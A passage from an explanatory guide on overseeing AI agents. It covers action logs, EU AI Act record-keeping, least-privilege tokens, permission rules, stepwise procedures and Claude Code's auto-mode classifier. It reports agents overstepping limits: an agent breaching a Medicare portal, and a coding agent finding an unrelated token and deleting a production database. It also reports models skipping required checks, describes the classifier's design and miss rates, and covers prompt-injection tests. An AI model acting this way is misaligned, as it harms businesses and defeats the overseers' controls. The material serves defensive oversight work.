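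A company should keep the agent's written reasoning, but the reasoning may be wrong or deliberately misleading, so the tool calls and the data are better evidence. If the log also holds the exact instructions, the answers the tools returned and the model version, investigators can rerun the task in a test system, unless the vendor has withdrawn that version.

### Records that nobody reads

In Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026, only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Far more used controls that apply beforehand, with 63% requiring approvals or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricting what the agent could access.

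About half of these developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. But code review can miss actions the agent took along the way, such as reading a password file or deleting data, because these may leave no trace in the code. Of the developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. For many of them, then, nobody examined the action either before or after it happened.

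The sample was not representative, and respondents were describing their own habits. The 20% is also hard to interpret because the survey combined logging and auditing in a single answer. Some coding agents save a record of each session automatically, so more developers probably have logs than said so, and fewer may read them. Some developers do seem to want better records. In response to a question about what would make developers give agents more freedom, 35% of the answers mentioned being able to see what the agent does and why. One developer asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

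Large AI companies, by contrast, have more records than they can read. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
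|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after a separate incident in July. OpenAI already had the evidence in its records, but might have taken longer to review them without the July incident.

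OpenAI knew about the breach for the next 29 days without telling the agency, and better logging would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day. OpenAI reported no evidence that the AI agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything, but anyone else who found the portal's flaw could still have exploited it.

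Anthropic was similarly slow to detect and report a smaller incident. In July its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic was lucky that the tip was marked as spam and so probably did little harm.

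A company with an invoice agent has far fewer records to review, and it can gain a lot simply by reviewing them sooner. Suppose the agent overpays 40 invoices a month by $1,500 each, and an auditor checks a random 5% of all payments and recognises every overpayment in her sample.

| When she reads the sample | Average overpayments before she finds one | Money overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| As payments go out | 20 | $30,000 |
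| At the end of each month | 46 | $69,000 |

She opens the same number of payments either way. If she checks at month-end, all 40 of that month's overpayments have already gone out, and in about one month in eight her sample contains none of them. The saving depends on someone correcting the agent straight away, and most of it disappears if nobody acts on her report for a month.

### What EU law requires companies to record

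The EU's AI Act covers making and keeping logs in more detail than reading them. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act doesn't specify exactly what the logs must contain, except for remote biometric identification, where they must include the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result.

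Under Article 19, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Deployers must also monitor the system, but the Act sets no timetable for reading the logs.

As of December 2026, these duties are not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that this year's amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains these articles. Like Article 14, they will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Data Protection Report (2026) adds that a company that follows the EU's technical standards, once they are published, will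 be presumed to comply.

Most invoice agents will probably fall outside these rules, but companies that use such agents still have other duties to keep records. US law requires public companies to keep books that accurately reflect their transactions in reasonable detail. Dumbris (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* that the delay did not affect DORA or NIS2, two sets of EU rules on digital resilience and cybersecurity. DORA requires financial firms to record all incidents involving their IT systems, which would include an agent disrupting a bank's payments.

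Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the Medicare breach, but it is often too short for fraud. In the ACFE's survey, the median fraud lasted 10 months even at organisations with management review, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would often have lost the earliest entries before it needed them. It would do better to keep the agent's logs as long as it keeps the invoices, which tax and accounting rules often require companies to retain for several years.

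### What a late discovery can still repair

A detective control can limit the damage only if there is still something to reverse or stop. How long that lasts varies enormously.

| What the agent did | What a reviewer can still do | How long that usually works |
|---|---|---|
| Posted a wrong entry in the company's own ledger | Reverse it | Until someone relies on the figures, for example in published accounts |
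| Overpaid an honest supplier | Ask for a refund or a credit | Often months, if the supplier stays in business |
| Deleted files | Restore a backup | Until the company overwrites the backup |
| Paid a criminal's account | Ask the bank to recall the money | Sometimes only hours |
| Leaked the payroll | Warn staff and close the leak | Too late to make the data secret again |

Correcting a decision afterward doesn't always undo the harm. The outside reviewer who overturned Cigna's denial of Nick van Terheyden's blood test could settle the bill, but a patient who had put off a test because of a denial would not recover the lost months. Reversing a wrong entry can also create new errors if other people have already acted on it, for example by ordering more chairs because the budget appeared to have room.

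Before giving an agent access to a tool, a company can compare how long the tool's actions stay reversible with how long it usually takes someone to notice a problem and act on it. A month-end review may well be soon enough for entries in the company's own ledger. Even a daily review could come too late for a payment to a bank account the supplier has never used, so the company needs to check the account before the money leaves.

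## Permissions, fixed steps and automated reviewers

Software can check each payment before the money leaves, so a person doesn't have to approve each one. The manager can decide once, in January, that the agent may pay only bank accounts that treasury has verified, and the software can apply her decision to every payment that year. She makes the decision when no payments are waiting for her approval, a colleague can read it, and the company can test it on last year's invoices before it takes effect.

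A company can set such limits by restricting what an agent can access, fixing the order of its steps, or having another program judge each action against written rules.

### Access the agent doesn't have

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. An invoice agent needs to read orders, receipts and invoices, draft ledger entries and request payments. It doesn't need to read the payroll, edit suppliers' bank details or release a payment, so its account shouldn't have those rights. This limit holds even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, because the database or the bank will reject an unauthorized request regardless of why the agent made it.

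Giving each agent its own account keeps the audit trail accurate and makes least privilege easier to apply. An agent that uses a clerk's login gets every right she has collected over the years. With its own account, it can have fewer rights than she does, and another agent that chases late deliveries can have different ones.

Software usually proves its identity with a *token*, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who holds the token can do whatever it permits. So limits on the agent's account achieve little if the agent can find a more powerful token elsewhere.

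### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's *staging* environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and chose to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

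The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (web addresses for its services) and did not know the token could also delete a volume. The volume had the same name in staging and in production, the live system that customers use. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

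Customers temporarily lost three months of bookings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane spent a day helping them rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway eventually restored the data from backups it kept elsewhere. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane.

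The agent's written safety rules didn't stop it from deleting the volume. One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive commands in git, the software programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover what happened. The agent still called the deletion a violation, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

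A narrower token might have stopped the agent. Railway's *Public API* describes account, workspace and project tokens. An account token works across everything the user can reach, while a project token works in only one environment. The agent had found an account token. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that a suitable scope existed but that the company hadn't made the choice obvious.

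| Limit | Would it have saved the production database? |
|---|---|
| A written rule against destructive git commands | No, the agent already had one |
| A token that works only in staging | Yes, if the agent could find no other |
| A token that works only in production | Probably not |
| A token that can only manage domains | Yes |
| A machine with no stored tokens for production | Yes |
| A 48-hour delay before any deletion takes effect | It would have let PocketOS undo the deletion |

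Custom domains are usually the public addresses of live services, so if PocketOS had chosen the narrowest project token for that job, it might well have chosen one for production. Railway's project tokens limit where the holder can act, but its documentation mentions no limit on which operations they allow. The agent might therefore still have been able to delete the volume.

The most dependable limit would have been to give the agent its own staging token and run it on a machine where it could find no others. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That distinction doesn't matter for least privilege, because an agent has access to everything it can find. A company should therefore search a machine for stored passwords and tokens before running an agent on it.

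Crane also called for confirmations that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to a person or a box where someone types the volume's name. A text message might have prompted Crane to ask why a routine task involved deleting anything. Typing the name would have been less useful here because the staging and production volumes had the same name. The deletion request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, which a busy reviewer could easily have mistaken for the staging volume's.

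Companies might prefer to start from a standard list of limits for agents, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hasn't finished one. NIST adapts its large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system through *overlays*. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them where necessary and adds guidance. NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together.

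NIST published a concept paper for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. As of December 2026, it lists no draft for either kind of agent system. NIST renamed the project in October because an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but it left its earlier documents unchanged.

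### Rules that users write themselves

In the meantime, the person using an agent often has to write the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well this works in a preregistered experiment, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the main data.

In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested. They included reading bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

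One group approved or rejected every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model sorted the actions | Wrote rules first |
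|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people who approved every action individually. Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing the rules took up much of the time that people saved on prompts. The remaining saving, about 13 seconds, could easily have been due to chance.

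Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

Some of the difference in approval rates could be due to who saw the prompts. Anyone who chose "never" for private information saw no requests to read it, so the people who answered those requests were more permissive. But that can't explain the overall result, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% when people decided on every action. Perhaps people assumed their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous, but the experiment can't confirm this.

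Both requests involving private information were for unrequested actions, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for this category, while 23 chose "ask", and most of those 23 then approved the requests. But they couldn't have known in advance that "never" wouldn't block necessary work here, and in the other categories "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

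Participants risked no money or data of their own. Unrequested actions are sometimes wanted. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, as did most people in the other groups. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the original sample showed a similar gap.

A company can write better rules than Yan's participants could because it knows its own process, can specify amounts and bank accounts, and can test a draft on past invoices. But like them, it will be tempted to choose "ask" whenever a decision is difficult, and an "ask" rule stops a bad payment only if the reviewer rejects it. Yan suggests using repeated decisions to propose narrower rules. For example, if the manager approves the same rent payment to the same account every month, the software could suggest allowing that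 payment while still asking about any other amount or account.

Someone also has to work out which tools a rule written in ordinary language covers. Yan built software that used a language model to do this from each tool's name and description. In a simulation, its "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. A company whose invoice agent has only a dozen tools can classify them by hand.

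### Releasing one step at a time

Permissions can stop an agent from doing something, but they can't make it do its job. An agent with permission to read the warehouse's receipt may request the payment without opening the receipt.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how often agents skip steps like this. They gave four language models written procedures for various kinds of office work and recorded which tools the models used, in 15,475 runs altogether. One procedure was for verifying business customers. When a model had the whole procedure in its instructions, between 31% and 49% of its correct answers came without any of the prescribed checks. For Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four, the figure was 48%. (Schabert and Peters say these runs used none of the required tools, but their measure includes any run that used fewer than half of them, so a few may have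 made some checks.)

A correct answer can hide a serious failure. If 95 of every 100 applicants are legitimate, an agent that accepts everyone without looking will be right 95 times but will also accept all five frauds.

Schabert and Peters's remedy was to put the procedure on a server that releases one instruction at a time. The agent carries out the instruction and reports the result, and only then receives the next one. With this arrangement, between 0% and 8% of each model's correct answers on customer verification came without the checks. Each model attempted 90 cases under each arrangement, which gives these totals for the four models:

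| Out of 360 attempts | Whole procedure at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 259 | 178 |
| Correct answers without the checks | 112 | 3 |
| Correct answers backed by the checks | 147 | 175 |

The models gave far fewer correct answers under the new arrangement, but more of those answers were backed by the checks. A company that measured only accuracy would have judged the change a mistake.

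Across 12 procedures, the share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools rose from between 76% and 95%, depending on the model, to between 95% and 99% when models received one step at a time instead of the whole procedure. This test is fairly lenient because it ignores the order of the calls and whether the model used the results. When the test required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with one step at a time.

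Releasing steps one at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, mainly because the software sent the growing conversation again at each step. It also slowed the work by a similar factor. A model that sees only its current instruction can't look ahead, which matters when a procedure has many branches. In classifying videos, the share of cases that models answered correctly while following the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. But it rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked traffic, where models had previously skipped many of the steps.

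An agent that follows every step will also follow a faulty one. In a warehouse procedure that Schabert and Peters excluded from their main results, a defective tool decided whether a bar code matched by checking whether the order number was even. A warehouse worker would probably have reported this fault. A model working one step at a time relied on the tool's result and was right in 45% of cases. Given the whole procedure, the same model was right in 57%, because it took the answer from the input data instead.

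Step records make faults easier to find. One customer service procedure had the agent consider escalating a complaint before considering whether it was already resolved. The records pointed to those steps, and another agent put them in the right order within a minute. The outdated invoice procedure in *TRACE* would be harder to catch this way, since every step would appear to work properly.

The server also releases the next step when the agent *reports* that it has finished. Schabert and Peters's models had usually used the tools, but a company shouldn't depend on that. It can instead hold the next step until the harness's own log shows that the agent has opened the warehouse's receipt.

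A company can enforce the most important steps without fixing the whole sequence. It could let the invoice agent decide when to email the warehouse or ask for a credit note, but block any payment request until the agent has read the latest receipt. This would keep much of the flexibility that a strict sequence removes. Schabert and Peters tested only the complete sequence, so the benefit of a partial rule is still unmeasured.

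### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Some actions are too varied for a fixed sequence or a simple list of permissions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a preview in March, and the company made it available to all Claude Code users in July.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so they go ahead. Edits within the project's folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later. The classifier checks most of the rest, including commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and work that the agent hands to another agent. If a company has its own rules to block an action or to ask a person about it, Anthropic applies those rules before the request reaches the classifier.

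The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again with more careful reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real cases of overreach missed from 6.6% to 17%.

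That trade-off may suit programmers better than accountants. If a company handled 300 payment requests a day, the quick filter would wrongly hold about 25 good payments, while the full system would hold about one. A company might reasonably accept the quick filter's higher false alarm rate for large payments if it has someone to review the held payments properly.

The classifier judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. These removals also limit what the classifier can check. A classifier with this design would receive a request to pay $15,000 for chairs, but not the receipt showing that only 90 had arrived. It might stop a payment that nobody had authorised,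 but it would probably miss this overpayment, so the company would still need the three-way match.

Deciding what a user has authorised is also difficult. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

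When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended. Without these limits, an agent could keep trying indefinitely and might eventually find a harmful version of the action that the classifier missed.

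According to Anthropic, auto mode is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add others. Users who want to take these actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier can still let a prohibited action through if it fails to recognise it. In Anthropic's tests of the earlier version, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

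Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a UK organisation that works on AI safety, to test the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the classifier didn't improve only by learning the test. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

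In another test, Trajectory Labs hid harmful instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the protection seems to have come from the models themselves.

In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but the published test results are for Claude Code. They may not apply when people use Claude to manage email or make purchases.

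Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and some of its customers do. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each tool call when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous delete commands completely. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most.

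### Is this still human oversight?

When a manager limits the agent to verified bank accounts, her decision affects every payment. Sterz and colleagues count changing a system's settings as a form of oversight, so she doesn't have to approve each action to oversee the agent. But she also needs to know when her limits are failing, and she can't learn that from payments she doesn't see.

The main reason to decide in advance is to save the manager's attention. If permissions and other rules settle 280 of her 300 daily requests, she has 24 minutes for each of the other 20, instead of 96 seconds. She could spend some of that time improving the rules, which would help with every later payment. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who approved actions individually caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%, so giving up most individual approvals may reduce protection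 very little.

A serious objection is that nobody can foresee everything an agent might do. At PocketOS, a rule prohibited destructive git commands, but the agent destroyed a storage volume, which had nothing to do with git. A longer list of forbidden actions would have helped only if its author had thought to include destroying volumes.

Companies can avoid part of this problem by listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else. The agent then can't delete a volume unless the list allows it, even if nobody thought to forbid it. But the agent will also have to stop for harmless actions that nobody anticipated, and someone will have to deal with the interruptions.

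A list of permitted actions doesn't help when a familiar action has an unexpected effect. An agent allowed to make payments of up to $500 could make 300 payments of $499 in one day and spend $149,700. A daily limit would prevent this, but only if someone had thought to set one. A payment could also follow every rule and still go to a supplier that went bankrupt that morning.

An automated reviewer handles unexpected actions better because it can judge an action's likely effect even when the action isn't on a list. But a model is then making the judgment, and it often makes the same mistakes as other models, including the agent it is checking. People still choose the reviewer, write its rules and decide how many misses are acceptable.

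Whether such limits amount to human oversight depends on what people do after setting them. If the manager regularly reads the blocked requests, checks a sample of the allowed ones and can tighten the rules, she is overseeing the agent, though not each payment. If a company switches on the vendor's default settings and never looks at the results, it has left most of the judgment to the vendor.

When a law or contract promises that a person will decide each case, even well-maintained rules aren't enough, because someone has to examine the case. Under the health plans in the Cigna lawsuit, a doctor who wrote excellent rules for an algorithm still wouldn't have decided any particular patient's claim.

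### Sorting the invoice agent's actions

The company also has to decide which actions need a person's attention. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notification, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. AWS recommends enforcing this in the software between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't classify its own actions.

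A simple calculation can help with the sorting:

**value of a review = chance that the action is wrong × loss the company couldn't recover × chance that the reviewer notices**

Suppose one in 100 payments of $200 to an established supplier is entirely wrong, but the company usually gets back 90% of the money. If a reviewer notices half of the errors, each review saves an average of 10 cents (0.01 × $20 × 0.5), which is less than the cost of her time.

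Suppose a supplier asks the company to send $15,000 to a new bank account. If one such request in 100 is fraudulent and the bank can recover only a fifth of the money, the same reviewer saves an average of $60 per request (0.01 × $12,000 × 0.5), which easily justifies a ten-minute phone call. If she caught only 13.6% of the frauds, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the review would be worth about $16. The company can gain more by helping her check properly than by sending her more requests.

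The numbers are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own. Some losses, such as a leaked payroll, are also hard to price. But the calculation shows why both stakes and reversibility matter. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders, receipts and invoices | Little harm, provided the agent can't send the data elsewhere | Lets it go ahead |
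| Draft a ledger entry | An accountant can correct it | Lets it go ahead and checks a sample |
| Ask a supplier for a credit note | The supplier may be confused or annoyed | Sends the clerk a copy, with ten minutes to stop the email |
| Pay up to $500 to a verified account, after a full three-way match | The supplier can usually return the money | Lets it go ahead within a daily limit, and lists it for the manager before that evening's payments |
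| Pay $13,500 for 90 chairs | A refund may be slow, and the amount matters | Waits for the manager's approval |
| Pay an account that the supplier has never used | The money may be gone within hours | Waits until treasury has called the supplier on a known number and verified the account |
| Change suppliers' bank details, its own permissions or its log | It could defeat the other controls | Gives the agent no access |

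The last row goes further than AWS's categories. The agent has no reason to do any of those things, so the company doesn't need a reviewer to reject them.

AWS also recommends a time limit for approvals, after which the request passes to another reviewer or the system takes a safe default action. For the chairs, the default might be to leave the payment pending and alert the clerk, since paying without approval would defeat the control.

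The same action can belong in different rows depending on how the agent performs it. Before the PocketOS incident, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the interface that the agent used took effect immediately. A company that had checked only the dashboard would have classified the deletion as reversible. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

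Delays can also make the invoice agent's actions safer. If the bank connection sends all payments at 6 p.m., the manager can cancel a $500 mistake before then. If the company later switches to instant payments, she loses that time, and payments that used to go through without her approval may now need it.
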